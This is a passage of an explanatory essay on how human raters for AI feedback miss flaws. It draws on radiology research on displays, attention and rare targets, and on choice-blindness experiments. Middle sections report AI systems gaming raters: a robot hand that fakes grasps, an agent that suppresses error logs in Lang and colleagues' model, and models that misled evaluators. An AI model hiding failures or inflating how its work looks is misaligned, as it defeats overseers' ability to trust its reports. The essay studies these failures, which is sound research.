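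### Disagreement as a difference in values

The usual objection to such filtering is that people disagree because they value different things. If raters represent the public, which is one of the roles Coyne describes, a lenient minority has as much right to a say as a strict majority. Removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters would raise the average harm rating, and an AI trained on the result would probably refuse more requests. That would be an improvement if the lenient ratings come from inattention, but a mistake if they reflect considered views.

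Methods for combining labels tend to treat disagreement between raters as either error or a real difference of opinion. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates each rater's reliability and the most likely true preference for each pair, explicitly assuming that a true preference exists. This is reasonable for factual questions, but on divisive ones the method will rate people who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable and give their labels less weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats a split vote as information about how opinion divides, and aims for a set of reward models whose disagreements match the split. This approach could mistake error for opinion, because a third of raters misreading an answer would produce the same split as a third disliking it.

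Ghafouri and colleagues accept that real differences in values exist and should count. They argue that researchers must first establish that a response reflects a preference, and that giving the same response over time and across wordings is evidence that it does. By that test, a rater who takes the minority side both times is more likely to hold a real view than one who switches.

Raters who consistently disagree with one another may still share the same values, because each may be sticking to a different interpretation of the question. One might take "helpful" to mean informative and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would rate consistently when asked again. Clearer instructions could remove this kind of disagreement, but they would not resolve a real conflict of values.

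Most existing data cannot show how much raters differ from one another and from themselves. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* notes that in many open datasets, no two people label the same pair. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice.

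## What the rater can see: screens, lighting and missing information

Some rating errors begin before the rater has judged anything, because the flaw never reached the rater's eyes. It may be on the screen but too faint or too small to see, or it may not be on the screen at all. A better monitor can reveal a faint flaw, but no monitor can reveal what the developer never displayed. (Raters also miss flaws in plain view, which is a problem of attention.)

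### What makes a detail visible

A detail stands out only if its brightness differs enough from its surroundings. Engineers measure a screen's brightness as luminance, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging*, revised in 2022, sets a minimum of 350 cd/m² for white and 1 cd/m² for black on the screens radiologists use for diagnosis. For mammograms, both minimums are 20% higher. Black should not be too dark, because the eye is poor at telling very dark shades apart. The ratio of white to black should be about 350, since a much larger ratio would exceed the range of brightness the eye can handle at once.

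Room light reflecting off a screen adds the same luminance to every part of the image. Suppose two dark patches give off 1.0 and 1.2 cd/m², a difference of 20%. If the screen also reflects 4 cd/m² of room light, the patches measure 5.0 and 5.2, and the difference shrinks to 4%. Two bright patches at 300 and 360 would still differ by almost 20%, so glare mainly hides detail in the dark parts of an image. The American College of Radiology therefore recommends that reflected light stay below a quarter of the luminance of the darkest grey. It also recommends keeping reading rooms dim, at 25 to 75 lux.

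Screens also differ in how they space the shades between black and white. DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2024), part of the technical standard for medical images, sets this spacing so that equal steps in the image data look about equally distinct in dark and bright areas. It is based on a model of the contrast an average person needs to see faint stripes in a small square. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM Technical Standard for Diagnostic Interpretation Displays*, a compliant screen spans about 600 just-noticeable differences between black and white, and its contrast may differ from the DICOM function by at most 10%.

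Most computers show 256 shades of grey, but a medical image can contain 4,096. On average, 16 shades in the image share one shade on the screen, so small differences disappear. Radiologists deal with this by using a "window" control, which spreads a narrow band of the image's values over the screen's full range. A reader who leaves the window at the wrong setting can miss something that is in the file but not visible on the screen.

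The size of the pixels limits how much fine detail a screen can show. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, a typical person can distinguish up to about 2.5 pairs of light and dark lines per millimetre. Each pair needs at least two pixels, so the finest pattern that a screen with pixels P millimetres apart can show is

$$f_{\max} = \frac{1}{2P} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.2} = 2.5 \text{ pairs per millimetre}$$

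Spacing pixels more finely than 0.2 mm therefore adds almost nothing at that distance. Enlarging the image can still help, because the eye is most sensitive to faint contrast in much coarser patterns, at about 0.5 line pairs per millimetre.

### Whether worse viewing conditions cause errors

The case for dim reading rooms is weaker than these rules might suggest. In *Bringing light to the reading room* (Joyce, Kassar and colleagues, 2026), four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding in 42 brain CT scans, 18 of which showed it. They read every scan in a room lit to more than 400 lux and again, over six months later, at 20 to 70 lux. They caught 97.4% of the cases with bleeding at both light levels. They correctly judged 97.8% of the scans without bleeding in bright light and all of them in dim light, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

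Joyce and colleagues conclude that the lighting guidelines, which rest on studies from 2007 to 2009, should be re-examined. But with only four readers, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The readers also found almost all the bleeding in both rooms, so the dim room could have improved detection only slightly. The researchers chose bleeding partly because it is a relatively objective finding, and subtler abnormalities might have given a different result.

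Room light did affect performance in an experiment with fainter targets. *Development of a randomised contrast detail digital phantom for observer detectability study* (2006) tested people on artificial images containing small disks instead of patient scans. Participants detected disks of 1.4 and 2.0 mm almost perfectly but did worse on smaller ones. Brighter room light reduced performance, and did so more on a monitor with a luminance of 80 cd/m² than on one with 120 cd/m².

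Brightening the screen along with the room may prevent this loss. *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* (2022) reviews earlier studies in which more room light made details harder to see, and notes that none of them had raised the screen's maximum luminance to match. In other experiments, which kept the ratio of white to black constant, a moderate increase in room light to less than 100 lux did no apparent harm and may have helped. The screen's remaining contrast therefore seems to matter more than the brightness of the room.

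Studies of different screens have also found little effect on accuracy. *Image Quality Characteristics of Handheld Display Devices for Medical Imaging* (2013) describes a study in which 13 radiologists read 31 MR scans of the spine on a first-generation iPad and on a standard monitor, with no significant difference in accuracy. *Tablets as an Option for Telemedicine* (2022) reports the same result for consumer tablets and medical workstations used to detect brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries.

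Pathologists, who judge colour as well as shades of grey, have found little difference between medical monitors and good consumer ones, according to a review by Xiong and Sirintrapun (2026), *Display performance and standards for primary digital pathology sign-out*. The choice of samples can produce such a result. One study in the review compared several monitors with a microscope for judging HER2, a protein that pathologists stain brown to help choose a cancer treatment. The results matched in every case, but the researchers had left out samples with only faint staining, where the screen is most likely to matter.

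A poor screen can also slow people down without making them less accurate. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* (Krupinski, 2014) describes an experiment in which six pathologists judged 250 images of breast tissue on the same screen with and without colour calibration. The area under the ROC curve was 0.857 with calibration and 0.849 without, a difference of about 0.05 in discriminability (d′), which is well within chance. But the pathologists took 4.9 seconds per image with calibration and 6.3 without. Raters paid by the item might not spend the extra time, and could lose accuracy instead.

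Together, these studies suggest that viewing conditions matter little when a flaw is obvious and more when it is barely visible. To check whether raters' screens are good enough, a developer should therefore test them on the faintest flaws that matter.

### Raters on their own screens

Consumer monitors can perform well when new, but their performance is harder to maintain. *Technical requirements and optimization strategies for home-based teleradiology workstations* (2025) reports that brightness can vary by more than 50% across a consumer screen, compared with less than 30% across a medical one, and that a consumer screen may drift noticeably after a few hundred hours of use. For this reason, the American College of Radiology discourages using consumer monitors for diagnosis and calls for measuring every diagnostic screen and its room lighting at least once a year.

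Radiology offers AI developers sensible precautions, though hospitals do not always take them. According to *Comparative Analysis of Total Cost of Ownership* (2025), the United States has few binding rules for screens used outside mammography, and some radiology practices do little or no quality control on their screens. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* (2026) notes that emergency doctors routinely read scans on ordinary monitors.

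Screen quality probably matters little for raters who compare written answers, because dark letters on a white page have far more contrast than a faint lung nodule, and raters can enlarge small text. Screen size may matter more. A typical item in the NVIDIA dataset described earlier is about 6,000 characters long, so a rater using a phone could not see both answers side by side and would have to compare one answer with a memory of the other.

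Rating images and video is closer to radiology. Uneven bands in a dark sky or a slight error in skin tone may be clear on one screen and invisible on another. Pairwise comparison gives some protection, because a screen that is too blue tints both images. But glare can still hide the difference between them. The rater then has to guess, and a reward model trained on many such guesses will score the two images about equally.

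Researchers who test picture and sound quality have long controlled for viewing and listening conditions. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendations BT.500, for television pictures, and P.910, for video, specify the screen, the room lighting and the viewing distance. Its P.808 covers speech tests that crowdworkers take on their own equipment. Since researchers can't control the room, they check the workers' hearing, equipment and surroundings as part of the task.

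AI developers could check raters' screens and lighting with the test patterns that radiology departments use. One pattern has faint bars at every level of grey, and all of them should be visible on a properly adjusted screen in a suitable room. The test has to be hard enough that inadequate setups fail it. The American College of Radiology advises against relying on an older pattern, a square that differs from its background by 5%, because practically any modern screen shows it.

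### A robot hand in front of the camera

Raters cannot see a flaw that the camera angle hides, however good their screen is. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while raters judged video clips of its behavior. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp although the hand held nothing.

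The trick worked because a flat image loses depth. From a single viewpoint, a hand around a ball can look almost the same as a hand some distance in front of it. Raters preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball, so training reinforced whatever produced that appearance. Hovering in front of the ball got the same approval as a real grasp and was presumably easier to learn.

Hiring more raters would not have solved this problem. If two scenes produce the same image, every rater makes the same mistake, and their high agreement hides the error, as with the broken links in Anthropic's data.

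OpenAI solved the problem by changing only what the raters saw. It added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side would probably have worked too. But both fixes depend on someone noticing the trick, which is easy with a simulated robot hand and much harder with an AI system that edits hundreds of files.

### Why hiding a failure can earn a better rating

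Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. In the model, an AI does a task and the rater sees only part of what it did, such as a log file. The rater considers what the AI might have done to produce that log, assigns a probability to each possibility, and rates the log by its average value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

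Suppose the AI takes a course of action s and the rater sees o as a result. G(s′) is the true value to the rater of any course of action s′, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater gives to s′ after seeing o. The apparent value of what the AI did is the average of G(s′) weighted by B(s′ | o). The rater chooses between two logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had a full view, so even with unlimited comparisons it would train the AI to maximise apparent value.

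Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that installs software. It has already installed graphics drivers and must decide whether to install CUDA, a second package that depends on them. It can try to install CUDA with normal logging, try with a command that suppresses error messages, or stop. Success is worth 11 points in total, and stopping is worth 1. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, while a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user would rather know that the installation failed.

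If the AI suppresses errors and the installation fails, the log mentions only the drivers. It would look exactly the same if the AI had stopped. Suppose the rater thinks each explanation is equally likely. The log then seems worth the average of −5 and 1, which is −2. That is bad, but better than the −4 for an honest error message. If the installation succeeds half the time, the three options compare as follows:

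| What the AI does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Trying with normal logging is truly the best choice, but suppressing errors looks best, so RLHF would teach the AI to suppress them. The rater in this example is already quite suspicious. More generally, let q be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing the quiet log, and let r be the extra penalty for hiding a failure. Suppressing errors looks better than logging them as long as

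$$1 - q(5 + r) > -4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With r = 1, the limit is 83%. A rater who was 80% sure that a quiet log concealed a failure would still reward the AI for concealing it. Raising the penalty to 5 points would lower the limit to 50%. The installation's chance of success doesn't affect the limit, because a successful installation produces the same log either way.

### Why suspicion is not enough

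A more suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. Trying it with normal logging is worth −2.5 points on average, so the AI should stop, which is worth 1 point. But if the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure, stopping, which leaves a quiet log, appears to be worth −4.4. RLHF would then teach the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater would score such attempts higher on average than stopping.

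An AI can also waste effort proving that it did the work. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the AI can choose to produce a long log that the user would rather not read. A sceptical rater rewards the AI for producing the log, while a trusting rater takes silence as a sign of success and so rewards it for skipping the installation. If the installation succeeds half the time and the log carries a one-point penalty, the AI does best by doing nothing whenever the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success.

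The researchers call the two kinds of failure "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification". In deceptive inflation, the AI looks better than the truly best AI would, partly by making the rater overestimate it more. In overjustification, it corrects a rater who underestimates it, but does worse work as a result. In AXRP's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, compares them to the ways a child might clean the house. The child can sweep dirt under the couch, or keep walking through the living room with a broom so that its parents, who are trying to watch television, see the work being done.

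Lang and colleagues prove that if what the AI does always determines what the rater sees, and RLHF settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Neither requires an intention to deceive. Emmons explains on AXRP that the AI may have learned by trial and error which behaviour gets good ratings.

Raters could learn what the AI tends to do and adjust their ratings. In the model, a rater who knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly would give ratings that were correct on average, even without seeing any logs. In the CUDA example, a rater who knew that the AI always suppressed errors would value the quiet log at −5, and suppressing errors would lose its advantage. But training keeps changing the AI's behaviour, so raters would have to keep revising their beliefs about something they can't see.

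### From toy examples to AI agents

These examples are deliberately small, but similar behaviour has appeared in language models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites two studies from 2024. In one, by Denison and colleagues, a model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that a checklist had been completed. In the other, by Wen and colleagues, models misled people who had limited time or skill into overrating the models' answers and computer programs.

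Users of AI assistants already give feedback on work they have only partly seen. Lang and colleagues point out that people who rated ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs up or down had not seen the web pages it had read to produce them. The log of an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, can run to thousands of lines. If the interface shows a short summary and collapses the rest, a rater who never opens the collapsed text has no more evidence than if it had been deleted, although they could still take the time to check it.

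A full view of the evidence helps only if the rater knows enough to interpret it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof. Every line is on the screen, but a rater without the necessary training cannot tell whether the proof is correct. To that rater, a convincing but false proof looks the same as a correct one, much as the robot hand's failure looked like a success.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

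A developer who knew what the rater believed could in principle correct for the limited view. Lang and Forré explain this with the robot hand. If a rater approves of a clip because the hand seems to be holding the ball, the approval correctly shows that the rater wants the hand to hold the ball. Training goes wrong if it credits that approval to a hand that is only hovering in front of the ball. It should reward the behaviour that the rater believed had happened.

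Lang and colleagues tested this approach on four versions of their software examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced the right behaviour in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The approach failed in the version where the AI suppresses errors and the rater thinks the two explanations equally likely. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the rater's choices don't show whether the user values one kind of success more than the other. A reward model that gives an enormous score to success with errors suppressed fits those choices as well as the correct one. Recording the command in the log would help, whereas collecting more ratings of the same logs would not.

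In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs this precisely. The original model requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They propose describing the rater's beliefs by a smaller number of features, such as whether the ball was grasped, and suggest that a large AI model might help estimate them. Their paper develops the theory but does not test it on real raters. The written reasons that some developers already collect with each label may be a simpler source of evidence. If a rater writes "it grasped the ball", the developer can check that belief against the simulator.

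## Where attention goes: why raters miss what is in front of them

Raters can miss a flaw even when it is on the screen, large enough to see, and they know enough to recognize it. The same happens in radiology, where a cancer is often visible in hindsight on an earlier mammogram that a radiologist passed as normal. To find out why, researchers have recorded where radiologists look.

### Looking at a flaw and missing it

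In the late 1970s, Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so the researchers sorted the misses by how long the radiologist's gaze had rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. That is about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the results:

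| Type of miss | Where the radiologist looked | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never near the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | Near the nodule, for less than 600 milliseconds | 25% |
| Decision error | Near the nodule, for more than 600 milliseconds | 45% |

The radiologists had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. A rater checking an AI's answer would make a search error by never reading a false sentence, a recognition error by skimming it without taking it in, and a decision error by reading it, considering it and accepting it.

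The line between recognition and decision errors is partly a convention. Waite and colleagues give gaze-time thresholds from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of image. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object to any single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In one study they review, radiologists described their search aloud as they read. Fewer misses were classed as decision errors using these descriptions than using gaze times. But describing the search also reduced the number of misses, so the method affected the errors it was measuring.

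There is firmer evidence that readers look at much of what they miss. According to the review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, radiologists had looked at missed nodules for more than a second in 65% of cases. When they looked at a nodule but missed it, they looked for an average of 3.1 seconds.

The proportions vary with the task, however. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* describes a study in which readers who watched a simulated flight through the colon made almost no search errors, presumably because the film guided their gaze along the only route. On CT scans, which consist of hundreds of slices, the proportion depends on the reader's strategy. Search errors made up 60% of the errors of "scanners", radiologists who look over a whole slice before moving to the next, and 30% of the errors of "drillers",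 who keep their eyes on one area while scrolling through the slices. Kundel and Nodine's percentages may therefore not hold for text.

### Finding one flaw and missing the next

After finding one abnormality in an image, a reader is more likely to miss another. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search" in the 1960s, on the theory that finding something makes a reader feel finished. Adamo and colleagues report that it accounts for up to a third of some kinds of reading error. To measure it, researchers take an X-ray with a real abnormality and make a copy with an artificial lung nodule added. If readers report the original abnormality less often on the copy, the nodule must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

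The theory behind the name has only partial support. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, and people searching simple displays rarely stop as soon as they find a target. Still, people who stop searching sooner after finding one target are more likely to miss a second.

Two other explanations have some evidence. One is that finding a target prepares people to see more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second items when the two items were identical. The other is that remembering the first target uses up attention or memory. People were more likely to find the second target when the first was removed from the display as soon as they found it. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of the three theories explains every result.

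Early laboratory studies exaggerated the effect because people tend to find the easier of two targets first. The second target is therefore usually harder, and people would miss it more often even if it appeared alone. With better methods of comparison, the effect is smaller but does not disappear. In some later studies of chest images, readers who had found a nodule reported fewer other abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting more than a loss of ability.

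A trivial flaw may distract AI raters from a serious one. A rater who notices a spelling mistake may then overlook an invented source in the same answer. In a pairwise comparison, a misspelling could even reverse the label if the rater marks down the answer that contains it and doesn't notice that the other answer is false. This is only a prediction, because these experiments used medical images, simulated baggage and arrays of letters.

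### Missing what nobody expected

People can also miss something large and strange while they look for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to find lung nodules in five CT scans. In the last scan, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five slices. As Brady recounts, 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. Those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and 12 of them looked straight at it.

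Expertise gave little protection. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, none of the novices who did the same task saw the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better. The gorilla is an odd test because radiologists don't look for gorillas in their work. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five such studies in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass.

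Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, argue that missed gorillas, missed tumours and missed typing errors have the same cause. The eyes rest on each point for about a quarter of a second. In a typical search display, a person could recognise any of about 17 objects around that point, but has time to identify at most 8 to 12. Attention favours objects that resemble the target, so a radiologist looking for small white nodules is less likely to attend to a large dark gorilla in the scan.

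People may attend to an object but not for long enough to recognise it. In this account, they gather evidence about an object until they recognise it or give up. A vaguely defined target takes more evidence to recognise, so they more often give up first. In one experiment, people looked for three particular objects, such as a certain shoe, and for anything belonging to three categories, such as any animal. They missed far more of the category targets than the particular objects. This suggests that a rater told to look for invented quotations will find more of them than a rater told to look for anything wrong.

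There is direct evidence that inattentional blindness affects reading. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors who were not radiologists four written radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one. The doctors had to list any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence into a passage about the patient's bones. For 44 doctors it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, beginning "Don't blink". For the other 46 it was "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light", which describes an eye examination and could not have come from that scan.

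Thirty-three of the 44 doctors (75%) noticed the television quotation, but only 10 of the 46 (22%) noticed the eye examination. Colleagues who knew that something was there found both sentences easily. Senior doctors did not do significantly better than trainees. Some doctors may have noticed the sentence but not mentioned it, because the form asked only about abnormalities. That could partly explain the low figure for the eye examination, which was a normal finding.

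The difference between the two sentences matters for AI because a language model's mistakes usually resemble the one that 78% of the doctors missed. An invented court case or a wrong dose usually matches the style and vocabulary of the text around it, and rarely looks like a line from a television show.

### When flaws are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having volunteers search images on a computer with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

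The main cause is a shift to a stricter criterion. If targets are rare, a doubtful object is probably harmless, and it makes sense to demand more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that produces the most correct answers when a share p of items contains a target:

$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

For a person with a discriminability (d′) of 2, the criterion that maximizes the percentage of correct answers is 0 when half the items contain a target, 1.1 when a tenth do, and 2.3 when one in a hundred does. The corresponding miss rates are 16%, 54% and 90%. The volunteers' criterion probably moved much less than this. Maximizing the percentage of correct answers is sensible only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which is seldom true of cancers or dangerous advice.

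People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many of the resulting misses are targets the observer never inspected. A shorter search gives people fewer chances to find a target or raise a false alarm, so in the overall figures it can look like a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Some laboratory misses are slips. People caught many of their own mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last response.

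Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working clinic. They chose 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and slipped them into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

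The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Faint images do not explain the difference, because all six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

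These rates give a criterion of about +0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, a difference that was probably not due to chance. Discriminability was lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8, but with only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because radiologists should have been more motivated there, where they believed the patients were real. But recalling a healthy woman has bad consequences only in the clinic. That difference alone could make radiologists more willing to report a cancer in the laboratory, however common cancer was. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists in ordinary practice miss cancers they can see, but weaker evidence about how much of this is due to rarity.

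An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) seemed to show no prevalence effect because, as Evans and colleagues explain, changing the proportion of abnormal cases left the area under the ROC curve unchanged. But that area covers every possible criterion, so it stays the same if readers merely become stricter. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. A Health Imaging news item titled *Radiology*, about a paper in the journal of that name, reports that expert radiologists' skill did not depend on how much disease they expected. This is also compatible with a rise in misses, if "skill" means discriminability.

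The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, the result suggests raters could miss most errors of one rare kind even if errors in general are common.

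### Ten thousand comparisons

Suppose a rater judges 10,000 pairs of AI answers and must flag any serious defect, such as a dangerous drug dose. In 100 of the pairs, one answer contains such a defect. No experiment has measured the rater's likely error rates, so the table uses those of the radiologists in Evans's study.

| Rater's error rates | Defects missed (of 100) | Sound pairs wrongly flagged (of 9,900) | All pairs judged correctly |
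|---|---|---|---|
| As in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer | 12 | 2,673 | 73% |
| As in the clinic, where about 1% did | 30 | 1,980 | 80% |

With the clinic's error rates, the rater misses two and a half times as many dangerous answers but has the better overall score. The 18 additional misses make up less than 0.2% of the data, and nobody would notice them in preference data, where raters commonly disagree on a quarter or more of pairs. If the developer rechecked 200 pairs at random, only about two would contain a defect.

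A rater who overlooks the defect still has to choose an answer, and will choose on other grounds. If these raters pick each answer equally often, 15 of the 30 misses will produce a label in favour of the dangerous answer. If the dangerous answer is usually better written, nearly all 30 will.

As AI systems improve, serious defects become rarer, so the prevalence effect should grow. But the studies of rare targets described here used images, and a rater comparing two answers may read every sentence anyway to decide which is more helpful. Differences between the answers, such as different doses, could also expose a defect. To measure the effect, a developer could give the same defective answers to two groups of raters, mixing them with many sound answers for one group and few for the other.

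### How much of an answer raters read

The closest equivalent of Kundel and Nodine's experiment for text is *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. People had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, so the researchers could record which words each person uncovered, for how long and in what order.

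People rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected than of the one they chose, an average of 22 words compared with 16. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. This is harmless if the early impression is right, but a rater may never see the only correct solution if it comes at the end of an answer that starts badly. The rater may also miss a dangerous recommendation at the end of an answer that starts well.

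In 54% of trials, people returned to a part they had already read. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the user's request in 26%. Among those who went back to anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. The researchers interpret this as a final check before submitting. If so, the check covers only the chosen answer and would not reveal that the rejected one was better.

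The three raters of each pair agreed only weakly (alpha 0.25). Raters who agreed with each other reread more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). The simplest explanation is that comparisons between similarly good answers cause both hesitation and disagreement, so a developer who discarded the labels of slow or hesitant raters might be discarding the hard items.

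Raters who agreed had read no more of the text than those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. But raters who all skip the same flaw will also agree. To find out whether skimming leads to errors, researchers would have to put known flaws at different points in the answers and see which ones raters catch.

The method may also have changed how people read. Several people in a pilot study complained that the mouse slowed them down, which could encourage skipping, while others felt that seeing only a few words at a time helped them concentrate. Researchers can identify only search errors with any confidence, because the recordings don't show whether a person who uncovered a false sentence failed to take it in or decided to believe it.

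### Judging an answer by its surface

Raters can see an answer's style and length at once, but checking whether it is true takes effort. A rater with limited attention may therefore judge by style and length instead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds, using criteria such as correctness, relevance and bias. The evaluators often confused these criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

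This fits the radiology report experiment, in which doctors overlooked a misplaced sentence because it sounded medical. But Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so their study cannot show whether density, the new forms or tiredness made the evaluators rely on appearances.

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, though not strongly. In de Langis and colleagues' sample, preferred answers averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's data and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score, so length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. Not all of a reward model's preferences come from raters, either. When Wu swapped half the labels at random,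 so that they carried no information, the model still tended to score longer answers higher.

Confidence is even harder to separate from quality, because people often have good reason to sound sure. Neither Wu nor Oliveira and colleagues isolated its effect, which would require showing raters the same facts in a confident and a hesitant version. The broken web links in Anthropic's early data are a clearer case of raters rewarding appearance, since a link makes an answer look well sourced even if it doesn't work.

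### Raters who do not notice that their choice has changed

People often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for one they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other one. People missed 87% of the swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Raters may likewise not pay close attention to the answers they choose.

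Wu adapted the experiment to preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer the person had rejected. Participants failed to report 182 of these 200 swaps, or 91%.

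One participant had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information".

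Not all the justifications followed the swapped answer. Wu had language models sort them by content and checked the results by hand. In 42 cases (21%), the participant gave reasons that fitted only the answer on the screen. In 71 cases (36%), the reasons were vague enough to fit either answer. In 69 cases (35%), participants described the answer they had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. These people apparently remembered their reasons and did not check them against the text on the screen.

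People probably noticed more than the 91% figure suggests. A justification counted as detecting the swap only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had chosen. Criticizing the answer did not count. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people described the manipulation in the questionnaire but had not reported any swaps. Some may have noticed but said nothing because they assumed it was a technical fault or did not want to make a fuss.

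The page also made the swap hard to detect, because it showed only one answer, without its A or B label. Professional rating tools often keep both answers in view, as Wu acknowledges. The sample was also small, and only 11 of the 50 participants reported any swap, so the true rate could differ from 91% by more than Wu's margin of error of about four points.

Failing to notice a swap also does not prove that the original choice was wrong or arbitrary. A person can choose carefully between two similar answers and forget the details a moment later. Participants' choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close. Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again to find out whether their first choices were stable.

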